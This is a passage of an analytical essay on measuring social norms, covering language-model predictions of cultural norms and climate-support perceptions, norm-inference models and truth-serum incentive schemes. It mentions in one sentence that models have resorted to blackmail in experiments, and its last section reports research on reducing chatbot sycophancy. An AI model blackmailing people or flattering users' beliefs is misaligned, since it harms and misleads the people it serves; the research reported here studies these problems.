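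This is probably right for some scenarios. The standard errors range from 0.04 to 0.53, which implies standard deviations from about 0.25 to 3.4. At the low end, nearly everybody gave the same number, so it hardly matters whether they were reporting a rule or an opinion. At the high end, the ratings were more scattered than random picks, which would have a standard deviation of 2.9. If those participants were describing one shared standard, many must have been badly wrong about it. It seems at least as likely that they disagreed about what is appropriate.

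Evidence from people who answered both questions also counts against the defence. In Bašić and Verrina's experiment, personal and social ratings each helped predict choices, which would be hard to explain if people could only report the perceived norm. Strimling and colleagues also support their view with research on pluralistic ignorance, which shows that people try to infer one another's attitudes. But pluralistic ignorance exists only when people's own judgements differ from their estimates of other people's, as they did in Riyadh.

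The defence would also limit what the result shows. If the ratings are reports of a perceived norm, then GPT-4.5 learned to predict the average perceived norm, and its accuracy isn't evidence about what Americans personally endorse. If the ratings are personal judgements, it predicts average endorsement well, but the claim that it beats nearly all humans no longer holds. The second reading seems better for most of the scenarios, because participants rated how appropriate the behaviour is on a scale that doesn't mention other people. Researchers could settle this by asking half of a new sample to give their own view and the other half to predict the average. Social Chemistry 101 mixed the two questions in a similar way, and its labels can't be separated afterwards either.

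Haggstrom also points out that, on either reading, knowing a norm differs from being inclined to follow it. A model can correctly predict that people would condemn blackmail and still resort to it in an experiment, as some have. A value learner therefore needs to be inclined to follow norms as well as predict them accurately.

### The same task in 90 societies

Accurate predictions for the United States don't guarantee accurate predictions elsewhere. In September 2026, three members of the same team published a much larger test, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They first asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average ratings. They then preregistered two predictions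 and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The first prediction was that the models would make societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. The ratio averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so the estimates varied, on average, less than half as much as the survey averages. Random error in the survey averages explains little of this gap, since correcting for it raises the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

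The models were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter. For a given scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 across scenarios within a society.

These results are compatible because one correlation measures how well a model predicts differences between scenarios within a society, while the other measures how well it predicts differences between societies on the same scenario. A model that always gave the worldwide average for each scenario would do well within each society, because people nearly everywhere object more to shouting in anger than to eating. But it couldn't predict whether people in Greece or Japan object more to eating in a particular place. The real models predict differences between countries somewhat better than this, but a developer who checks a model in one country at a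 time could easily miss how limited those predictions are.

Within each society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so a general tendency to give cautious ratings can't explain why their ratings differed so little between societies.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. Averaged over ten situations, GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The second registered prediction, that the models would do better on behaviours people consider vulgar, also held. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour, so models have more text to learn from. They treat this as provisional because there were only 15 behaviours.

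The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. Much of that pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied, so it may not reflect better knowledge of those societies. Asking in the local language raised the correlation across societies slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models, asked in either English or Arabic, recovered the differences between Algerians and Saudis, who had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

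The researchers also repeated the comparison with individual participants, which favours models for the reason already given. In the average society, GPT-5.4 beat only 46 percent of respondents, GPT-5 beat 55 percent, Gemini 58 percent and Claude 82 percent. Results ranged from 2 to 99 percent across societies. The scenarios and the scale differed from those in the American study, so location isn't the only possible reason for the drop. Still, the near-perfect scores of 2025 don't hold worldwide.

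If a developer doesn't name a country, a model tends to default to its own estimate of American ratings. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. But those ratings weren't especially close to what Americans in the survey had said, and the answers from between 3 and 23 other societies were a better match.

The models are also unreliable at estimating how norms have changed. Eriksson and colleagues compared the survey with one from about twenty years earlier and asked the models to estimate both. The models got the direction of change right in 46 to 65 percent of scenarios. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right in 56 percent.

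The survey's samples weren't representative, and on average 70 percent of respondents were students, which could explain some of the disagreement between the models and the survey. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict students' ratings and compared its estimates with students' answers, the correlation across societies was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general question and the full sample.

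### What people think others would pay

For everyday manners, a person's own view and the norm they perceive may often agree. On climate change the two differ widely, which makes it a better test of whether a model can distinguish them. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In the survey, 69 percent of people said they would be willing to give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. When asked how many others in their country would be willing, people guessed 43 percent on average. Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country.

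With the reward-model formula, 69 percent gives a score difference of +0.80 in favour of contributing, and 43 percent gives −0.28. The choice of training data therefore reverses the conclusion, as it did in the example of the invented firm.

Respondents did not have to act on their answers, so the 69 percent may be too high. As in the value surveys, the 26-point gap could arise because people both exaggerate their own willingness and underestimate that of others. The question also concerns what people would do rather than what they think is right, so the guess of 43 percent is a belief about others' willingness, which is close to a perceived norm but not identical to one. Andre and colleagues asked separately about what is right, and 86 percent agreed that people should try to fight global warming.

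None of this matters much for testing whether a model can predict the guesses, because the target is what people said they believed about others, whether or not they were right.

### Four models and eight levels of information

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to predict the average guess in each of the 125 countries. The prompt specified that the models were to estimate people's beliefs about others' willingness, not the willingness itself. The models were small or older ones even when the researchers queried them, between November 2025 and January 2026, though the paper calls them state-of-the-art. The results may therefore be weak evidence of what current frontier models can do.

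The researchers varied how much information the prompt gave, using eight levels. The first gave only the country's name. The next four each added one kind of information: the population's age, education and religiosity; the economy; the average temperature; and the share of people who had said they were willing to pay. The last three combined these, and the eighth included them all. The table shows the average error in percentage points. Its final column gives the gap, averaged over countries, between true willingness and the model's prediction of what people guessed, when the prompt included all the information. The real gap was 28.7 points, slightly wider than the worldwide 26 because here every country counts equally.

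| Model | Name only | Name and true willingness | Everything | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 14.2 |

The figures for "everything" come from random subsets of countries, so small differences from the previous column mean little. On the same subsets, ordinary regression models trained on the survey results of other countries were off by 4.7 to 4.8 points, about the same as Claude.

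Two simple rules provide a baseline for these errors. The first subtracts 28.7 points from each country's true willingness. The published confidence interval implies that the gap has a standard deviation of about 8.8 points across countries, so this rule would miss by about 7 points. The second predicts the worldwide average guess for every country. A rough calculation from the regression's fit suggests that this rule would also miss by about 7 points.

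When given only the country's name, no model did better than a rule that ignores which country it is. Claude and Llama got the overall level roughly right, but their predictions captured little of how countries differ. The models in the study of everyday norms had the same weakness. When the prompt included the true willingness, Claude and Llama did better than the simple rules, though Llama lost that advantage when the prompt also included all the other information.

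The paper also reports a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's predicted gaps and the real ones. As with Elster and colleagues' correlations, the two sides of the comparison overlap. Both include the true willingness, so even a model that gave the same guess for every country would get some correlation. The errors in percentage points aren't affected by this overlap.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini became less accurate when given the actual share of people willing to pay. In Argentina, 62 percent were willing, but people guessed 38 percent on average. Subtracting 15 points from the true figure, about what the two models did across all countries, gives 47 percent. Their estimates fell about halfway between what people are willing to do and what people believe about one another. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's error came from estimating too high. By a rough calculation, lowering all its estimates by 13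 points would cut the error by more than half, but only someone with survey data would know to do that.

All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Income per person explained between 11 and 27 percent of the variation in error. Powdthavee and Geiger recommend using models to supplement surveys in these countries, rather than replace them. That is sensible, but these countries are also the least able to afford surveys.

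The researchers also asked the models 24 questions about climate policy in the United States, drawn partly from Sparkman and colleagues' survey. Llama's answers were off from the public's average guess by 3.7 points, Claude's by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's by 17. Gemini gave no answers, probably because a safety filter blocked questions about policy.

### Remembering the survey or working it out

A model might predict the guesses well because its training data included text about the survey. According to the training dates that Powdthavee and Geiger list, the results could have been in the training data for Claude, Llama and Gemini. The researchers told the models not to use remembered statistics, but giving that instruction doesn't show that the models followed it.

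The researchers therefore removed or falsified parts of the prompt. Leaving out the true share of people who were willing raised the error by 1.5 points for Claude and 2.2 for Llama, so both models had been using it. In another test, the researchers falsely told the models that 75 percent were willing in countries where the true share was low and 15 percent where it was high. This raised the error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. Claude's error rose by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Swapping the names of rich and poor countries changed the errors by less than a point.

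Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models reasoned from the information in the prompt. The test with false figures supports this less than it seems. Suppose 70 percent of a country is willing to pay, people there guess 41 percent, and a model always answers 15 points below the figure it is given. Given the true figure, it answers 55, an error of 14 points. Given a false figure of 15 percent, it answers 0, an error of 41 points. The models' average error rose by only about 5 points, far less than this method would produce, so they must have given the false figure much less weight than the true one or relied on other information. Claude, the most accurate of the four, was affected least.

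The name swap is also weak evidence. The models showed little knowledge of individual countries when given only a name, so a false name could do little to change their predictions.

Comparing the models gives better evidence against memorisation. GPT-4o mini's training data reportedly ended in October 2023, before the survey appeared, yet when given only a country's name, its estimates were off by 9.0 points, not much more than Claude's 7.6. Gemini had the latest training data and did worst. Powdthavee and Geiger also point out that the national figures are in an interactive map that a model is unlikely to have been trained on. But the worldwide averages of 69 and 43 percent appear in ordinary text, and a model that had memorised only those could get the general level right. Memorisation may have helped Claude and Llama somewhat, but it can't fully explain how models approximate what people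 believe about one another.

### The prompt decides which norm comes out

Claude and Llama fairly closely reproduced the public's misperception of how many people are willing to pay to fight climate change. This was correct because the researchers had asked for the public's perception. If a developer wants to know how many people are actually willing to pay, the same answer is wrong by more than 25 points. A prompt such as "Do people support paying to fight climate change?" doesn't specify which figure the developer wants, and the developer may not notice which one the model gives.

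The wording probably matters less for everyday manners. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models about 30 scenarios in two ways. One prompt asked for the average rating people would give, and the other asked directly how appropriate the behaviour is in that society. The estimates were about equally accurate, though the direct question did slightly better in three of the four models. Neither question was about what people think others consider appropriate, which has a different answer where people misjudge one another, as they do about climate change.

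Again, which norm to ask a model for depends on how the answer will be used. Powdthavee and Geiger have in mind a charity that wants to correct a misperception by publishing what people actually think, as the researchers did in Riyadh. The charity has good reason to ask for the perceived norm, because it needs to know how large the misperception is in each country.

A developer could also use a model's predictions as labels for training another model. The prompt would then play the role of the instructions given to human annotators, but ambiguity would be a worse problem because a single model is likely to read the prompt the same way thousands of times. Its labels would look consistent even if they recorded the wrong norm, whereas human annotators who read a question differently produce scattered answers.

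Neither team asked the same model for both norms on the same subject and checked both answers. Powdthavee and Geiger's most successful prompts included the true willingness, which a developer who needs a prediction often won't have. The climate survey contains the correct answers for both norms in 125 countries, so researchers could give current models only a country's name, ask for each norm separately, and check the answers against the survey. This would test whether a model predicts a gap between the two norms and whether it correctly predicts where the gap is largest.

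## Designs that use both answers: a norm-inference model and the Bayesian truth serum

Asking people both for their own view and for their guess about everyone else's shows how their guesses vary with their own opinions, which the two averages don't reveal. With some strong assumptions, a researcher can use the paired answers to infer a quantity that nobody reported. She can also use them to pay people so that an honest opinion earns more than a popular one.

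### One hidden standard behind both answers

Lin assumes that each situation has a standard of appropriate conduct, S, that is the same for everybody but that nobody observes directly. For example, if each member of a group has $10 and must decide how much to pay into a common pot, S is the contribution that is actually appropriate. Everybody starts with the same prior belief about S, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance ν_s. Each person then receives a private cue y, equal to S plus a random error with variance ν_ε. The cue could come from a gut feeling, a memory or personal experience.

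Her own view, which Lin calls her personal value, is her best estimate of S once she has the cue:

personal value = (1 − w) × μ + w × y, where w = ν_s / (ν_s + ν_ε)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It increases as the prior becomes vaguer or the cues become more accurate.

To judge what others think appropriate, she has to start from her own estimate of S. She expects the others' cues to average out at that estimate, and she knows that they will mix their cues with the prior just as she did. Her perceived norm is therefore

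perceived norm = (1 − w) × μ + w × personal value

This puts the perceived norm closer to the prior than her own view is. The example in the table is invented, not taken from Lin's paper. The prior mean is $3, the true standard is $7, and the two variances are equal, so w is 0.5.

| Person | Private cue | Own view | Perceived norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $5 | $4.00 | $3.50 |
| Ben | $7 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
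| Cara | $9 | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| Average | $7 | $5.00 | $4.00 |

Ana and Ben both guess that the others favour less than they do, so most of the group misjudges the rest, which is pluralistic ignorance. Only Cara guesses correctly. She favours the most and also guesses highest, which is the false consensus effect. Sensible guessing from limited information is enough to produce both patterns. Nobody in the example is vain, hides an opinion or has seen an unrepresentative sample of strangers, so finding these patterns in a survey doesn't show that people are biased.

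### Working back to the standard

A researcher who saw only the last two columns could recover the $3 and the $7. This calculation isn't Lin's either, though it uses Lin's equations. If she plots perceived norms against personal values, the points lie on a line with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1.5. In the model, the slope is w and the intercept is (1 − w) × μ, so

μ = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3

S = (average own view − 1.5) / 0.5 = (5 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 7

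The second result is equivalent to S = average own view + (average own view − average perceived norm) / slope. The estimate therefore always lies beyond the average own view, on the side away from the average perceived norm.

The $7 is a new candidate for "the actual norm". Prevailing endorsement averages $5 here, and the perceived norm averages $4. A very large group would settle on about $7 if its members could pool all their private cues, so $7 is a sensible target for a value learner if there is a common standard. Ana, Ben and Cara alone would reach only $6, because with three cues they would still give the prior some weight.

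Dividing by the slope magnifies any error in how people describe their own views. If everybody exaggerates their own view by 50 cents to look generous, the average own view becomes $5.50, the gap between the averages grows to $1.50, and the estimate of S rises to $8.50. Even without exaggeration, random error in people's own answers distorts the estimate by flattening the slope. The estimate is $7.50 at a slope of 0.4 and $9 at 0.25. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem with the value surveys, where nobody could tell whether people misdescribed themselves or one another, because it assumes that people describe themselves accurately.

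This calculation can fail badly, as the American panel's ratings of power show (2.99 for self and 4.07 for others). The panel's reported averages imply a slope of about 0.48, which puts the "standard" at about 0.7, below the scale's minimum of 1. This isn't a fair test of Lin's model, which is about appropriate conduct rather than the importance of power, but a developer with survey answers about self and others could easily run the same calculation.

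### If there is no common standard

Suppose half the group sincerely thinks $4 is right, the other half thinks $6 is right, and no fact settles which half is correct. People still use their own opinions to guess other people's, and the first half guesses $3.50 while the second guesses $4.50. The averages are again $5 and $4 and the slope is again 0.5, so the calculation still returns $7.

In this group, $7 is more than anyone approves of. A learner that adopted it would be wrong about both what everyone endorses and what everyone expects. A larger survey would not expose the mistake, because the answers fit a common standard as well as they fit two camps with different values. The researcher has to decide on other grounds whether a common standard exists. One is plausible for a workplace rule that everyone half remembers, but much less so for abortion or the duties of adult children.

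### Telling people one answer or the other

Lin built the model to compare ways of informing people about norms. Suppose a person learns the average answer of ten earlier participants who faced the same standard. Under Lin's formulas with equal variances, each additional $1 in that average raises the person's own perceived norm by the following amount.

| Reported figure | She alone sees it | Everyone knows that all have seen it |
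|---|---|---|
| Average own view | $0.83 | $1.81 |
| Average perceived norm | $1.67 | $3.61 |

Perceived norms have a larger effect because they stay closer to the prior. A recipient who understands this infers that a $1 change in perceived norms reflects a large change in the cues. Public figures have a larger effect because the recipient expects everybody else to revise their views too.

The first prediction depends on recipients making a difficult correction. Someone who takes "people think others favour $4" at face value won't make it, and the paper is pure theory, with no experiment to show how people respond. The second has some support from a field study in Kyrgyzstan, cited by Lin, where information about support for women in politics raised women's attendance at community meetings more when they heard that others in the community would also receive it. A popular chatbot could have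 a similar effect if its users assume that everyone gets the same answer.

### Paying for an answer that predicts someone else's

Lin's model treats the answers as honest. Other researchers have tried to give people an incentive to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Krupka and Weber's payments for matching the most common answer don't create that incentive for questions about personal opinions.

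Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed an alternative called peer prediction in 2005. The researcher converts each person's answer into a forecast of what another respondent will say, then pays that person according to the forecast's accuracy. In the invented firm, employees who approve of leaving at closing time believe that 46 percent of their colleagues approve, and those who disapprove believe that 26 percent do. The researcher therefore enters a forecast of 46 percent for anyone who answers "appropriate" and 26 percent for anyone who answers "inappropriate". Under the payment rule, a person's expected payment is highest when the forecast matches her real belief, so an approver expects to earn the most by saying that she approves, even though she expects to be outnumbered.

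The researcher must already know what each kind of respondent believes, and she seldom does. There is also evidence that people learn to cheat. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 payment schemes of this general type, describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which MTurk workers played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon began to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. Cheating was easy in this game because people played repeatedly and could see what each combination of answers would earn.

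### The Bayesian truth serum

The method that Prelec (2004) proposed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* doesn't require the researcher to know what people believe, because it asks them. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Her payment depends on two scores. The first is

information score = ln(actual share giving her answer / predicted share for her answer)

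The predicted share is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions, which is slightly below the ordinary average when the predictions differ. The score is positive if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, whether or not most people gave it. The second is

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)

This is zero if she predicts every share exactly and negative otherwise. It gives her a reason to take the second question seriously.

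Suppose 40 of 100 people endorse a practice, and everybody predicted that 20 would.

| | The 40 endorsers | The 60 others |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +0.69 | ln(0.60 / 0.80) = −0.29 |
| Prediction score | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.59 | −0.39 |

Everyone predicted 20 percent, so everyone gets the same prediction score, 0.4 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) + 0.6 × ln(0.8 / 0.6). When the two scores are weighted equally, as they are here, the totals across the group always add up to zero, so the endorsers gain what the others lose.

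People answer before they know the shares, so the method requires each person to expect her own answer to be the surprisingly common one. This condition holds in the invented firm. An approver believes that 46 percent approve, but she expects disapprovers to guess lower, bringing the average guess to about 35 percent. She therefore expects approval to be more common than predicted. A disapprover believes that 74 percent disapprove and expects an average guess of about 69 percent, so she also expects her own answer to be more common than predicted. These expectations arise from the false consensus effect, usually treated as an error, because each person regards her own opinion as some evidence about everyone else's.

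The truth serum therefore targets prevailing endorsement and doesn't require a question to have a correct answer. The hidden quantity that people reason about can be the share of the group that holds each opinion, which is a fact even when the opinion is a matter of taste. That makes the truth serum a better fit for values than the attempt to recover Lin's standard. Lehmann doubts that methods like this suit philosophical questions, because most of them assume that people see noisy signs of a shared truth. The objection is weaker when the shared truth is only how many people hold each opinion.

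### Where the guarantee fails

Prelec guarantees that honesty maximises a respondent's expected score if everyone else is honest too. The guarantee also assumes that respondents all start from the same prior about how opinions are distributed, and that their beliefs differ only because each has learned her own opinion. In the firm, the guesses of 46 and 26 percent are consistent with a shared starting belief that 32.5 percent approve.

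Real groups may not share a prior. Lehmann points to public datasets in which respondents evidently started from very different beliefs. An approver might think that 46 percent of her colleagues approve but that everybody else will guess 60 percent. She would then expect approval to be rarer than predicted, so she would expect to score ln(0.46 / 0.60) = −0.27 for answering truthfully and +0.30 for claiming to disapprove. She could easily believe this if she thinks she has seen through a pretence that fools her colleagues.

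The guarantee also requires a large group. In a group of three, a respondent's own answer adds 33 percentage points to the share of whatever she says, which matters most for an answer that few people are expected to give. For example, if three employees have the firm's beliefs and their uncertainty about the true share follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown proportions, a disapprover can expect a total score of about −0.10 for telling the truth and +0.22 for pretending to approve. In a very large group with the same beliefs, she can expect about half a point more for telling the truth than for lying. The group size at which honesty starts to score higher depends on the prior, which the researcher doesn't know. Later designs work with as few as three people, but the first of them handles only yes-or-no questions.

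Collusion is harder than under Krupka and Weber's matching method, though still possible. If all 100 employees agree to say "inappropriate" and predict that everybody will, they each score zero, whereas matching would pay them all. But if everybody reports the opposite of what they think and adjusts their predictions accordingly, they earn exactly what honest people would.

### Dropping the prediction question

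*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes a method in which respondents give only their own answer. The researcher pays a respondent if her answer matches one other person's, and divides the payment by how common that answer has been so far, so a match on a rare answer pays more.

Suppose a public record of earlier answers in the firm shows 32.5 percent approving, the same as the shared prior. A match pays $1 divided by the recorded share, and the table gives each employee's expected payment.

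| | Says "appropriate" | Says "inappropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Approver (expects 46% to approve) | $1.42 | $0.80 |
| Disapprover (expects 26% to approve) | $0.80 | $1.10 |

Both do better by being honest. With a flat payment for matching, the approver would have said "inappropriate". But the method works only if the record is close to what people believed at the start. If the record showed an even split, both answers would pay $2 for a match, and the approver would again do better by lying ($1.08 on average, against $0.92 for honesty). Holding a view must also raise people's estimate of how common that view is by a larger proportion than it raises their estimate for any other view. Lehmann reports two trials of this approach, one on students grading each other and one on self-reports from online workers. Both found a small but statistically significant improvement in the data.

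### What happens when people answer for a score

The truth serum's scoring formulas are too complicated for most respondents, so researchers rarely explain them. They usually tell respondents that a scoring method exists and that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and observes that most tests of the truth serum measure the effect of that promise rather than the effect of the formulas.

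The promise seems to work. The table shows two of the experiments in Lehmann's review. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on whether their group should donate to a public good. In both studies, some people's decisions were carried out and others' were hypothetical.

| | Real decision | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with the promise |
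|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Voted to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

People greatly overstated their generosity when nothing was at stake, and the promise removed most of the exaggeration in the first study and over a third of it in the second. These results are useful to anyone collecting personal endorsements because they are evidence of errors in people's own answers, separate from errors in their guesses about others. The second study also found that warning people about the tendency to exaggerate worked as well as the promise. A warning is cheaper and doesn't require telling people anything false.

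The promise that honesty pays best may not be true. It holds only if the method's assumptions are met and everyone else answers honestly, which no researcher can guarantee. One survey promised to reward psychologists for telling the truth about whether they had engaged in dubious research practices. It also asked them how many colleagues who had done so would deny it, so the researchers evidently expected some dishonesty. Lehmann worries that respondents who discover that such promises may be false will stop trusting instructions.

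Evidence for the scoring rule alone is thin. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people said whether they recognised a series of names, some of them made up. No one promised them that honest answers would score higher, but they saw their truth-serum scores as they answered, and they claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names as the survey progressed. This suggests that people can learn from the scores. However, whether someone recognises a made-up name has a definite right answer, and someone asked about her values can't discover in the same way that she was wrong.

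The research closest to values is on philosophical opinions, and its results are mixed. Schoenegger found that the promise changed the answers to four of seven questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. A change also wouldn't show by itself that the new answers were more sincere. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these mechanisms yet. For a developer who wants annotators' own opinions, a private setting and a clear instruction to answer for themselves seem like better choices than an elaborate payment formula.

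### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can be used to pick one answer for the whole group. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

For example, suppose 100 people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty-five say yes and guess on average that 85 percent will agree with them. The other 35 know that the capital is Canberra and that many people get this wrong, so they guess on average that 65 percent will say yes. The average guess across all 100 people is 78 percent for yes and 22 percent for no. "No" received 35 percent, more than predicted, so the rule correctly picks it even though most people said yes. This works because the people who wrongly say yes underestimate how many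 will disagree with them.

MIT News reports that the researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks at auction. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a simple majority vote, and 22 to 24 percent fewer than two methods that used people's confidence. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues later reproduced the original findings, but that their own study showed no significant advantage over majority voting, and that three further studies found little benefit. Many of the original respondents also did barely better than chance, so their answers contained little knowledge for any rule to extract.

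Computer scientists have adapted the idea to machines. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) uses it to combine the outputs of several classifiers, training extra models to predict how far the classifiers will agree. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) divides the probability a language model assigns to an answer after a question by the probability it assigns to the same answer after only a question mark. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on a test built around popular misconceptions. Goel restricts the claim to questions with objectively right and wrong answers.

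### Surprise as a guide to values

Prelec and colleagues suggest that the rule could also settle disputes about artistic merit, law and history. It would be natural to try it on moral questions too, since some moral disagreements depend on experience that few people have. Nurses may know both what a particular treatment does to dying patients and that most of the public has no idea. If their judgement is better for that reason, the rule might select their answer where a vote would not.

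But the rule responds the same way to a view that people underestimate for any other reason. In the earlier example, 40 percent endorsed a practice and people predicted 20, so the rule would select endorsement even though 60 percent reject it. Or suppose 5 percent of a country belongs to a sect that most people have barely heard of. Members guess that 10 percent of the country shares their views, and everybody else guesses 2 percent. The average guess is 2.4 percent, so the sect's views are surprisingly popular. A small group of far-sighted reformers could produce the same numbers. A researcher can check the rule on questions about capitals by looking up the answers, but she can't check it that way on questions about values.

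A rule that favors answers more common than people predicted is especially likely to favor views that people keep to themselves, because others seldom hear these views and underestimate how common they are. If 30 percent of parents approve of hitting children in an anonymous survey and the average guess is 15 percent, a value learner that follows the rule would learn to approve of it.

With two options, the rule changes the result only when it overrules a majority. In Riyadh, men underestimated their own majority in favour of women working, so the rule picks the majority's view, as a simple count would. PsyPost quotes Seung as calling the method "elitist" in the sense that it looks for people with expert knowledge. That aim is reasonable for a diagnosis, but using the rule on a question of values assumes that some people are experts on values and that holding a view that is more common than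 people expect is a sign of expertise. The evidence from factual questions supports neither assumption.

A developer can still use the truth serum to collect opinions without using surprise to choose between them. In the example with 40 endorsers, the endorsers' high scores give them an incentive to be honest but don't make endorsement correct. The developer would train the reward model on the 40 percent endorsement rate, which gives a score difference of −0.41. If she instead weighted each label by its owner's score, she would in effect be applying the surprisingly popular rule.

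### Training a chatbot with the truth serum

In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the truth serum as a training signal to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with what a user seems to believe. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, they gave a small language model, SmolLM3-3B, true-or-false questions together with a user's opinion about the answer. For each question they sampled 64 replies and treated them as 64 survey respondents. Each reply contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true".

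The researchers scored each reply with Prelec's formula and used the score as its reward. Their training method compares replies to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, without needing the correct answer. A reply that only repeats the user's opinion gives no information about what the model would otherwise have said. Once the predictions account for how often replies do this, repeating the user should no longer be more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, a sycophantic reply scores lower on average than an honest one. The proof treats the replies as people with private evidence and a shared prior, and it doesn't establish that training will reduce sycophancy.

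On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent. Accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent under this pressure and fell by 2 points without it. Training on examples with correct answers reduced the share to 1 percent and used roughly one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore attractive mainly when correct answers are unavailable.

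The effect didn't carry over well to other models. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often answers changed under pressure when the prompt asked only for true or false.

| Model | Change |
|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.0 |

Even the figure for Phi-3 is doubtful. During training, the model collapsed into giving the same answer regardless of the user, and the researchers used the correct answers to pick an earlier version by hand. In a second test, where a user pushed back over five turns, all five models held their position for longer on average, though the improvement was statistically significant for only three. The researchers trained each model only once for each test, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

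It is also unclear why the method works when it does. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the information score, the part meant to favour honesty, SmolLM3 collapsed onto a single answer. When they rewarded only the prediction score, which doesn't depend on the answer, sycophancy fell by 14 points, which they say their theory can't explain. A version of the Peer Truth Serum with no prediction question reduced sycophancy by 15 points. They conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers is what matters.

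For human values, the main limitation is that the 64 respondents are all the same model. Their disagreement reflects the model's own uncertainty, so the reward reinforces what the model already tends to say and can't reveal what any group of people endorses. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that a model with false beliefs would keep them. The prediction question asks how people would answer, but the score checks the prediction against the model's other replies, so a model that predicted public opinion accurately would lose points if its own answers differed from the public's.

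Resistance to pressure is also less clearly desirable outside factual questions. A chatbot shouldn't change its answer when a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. But if a user says that she cares more about her career than about living near her family, and asks whether to take a job abroad, the chatbot needs to take those priorities into account to answer well. A model that had learned to give the same advice whatever she said about herself would pass a test for sycophancy even though it ignored her values.
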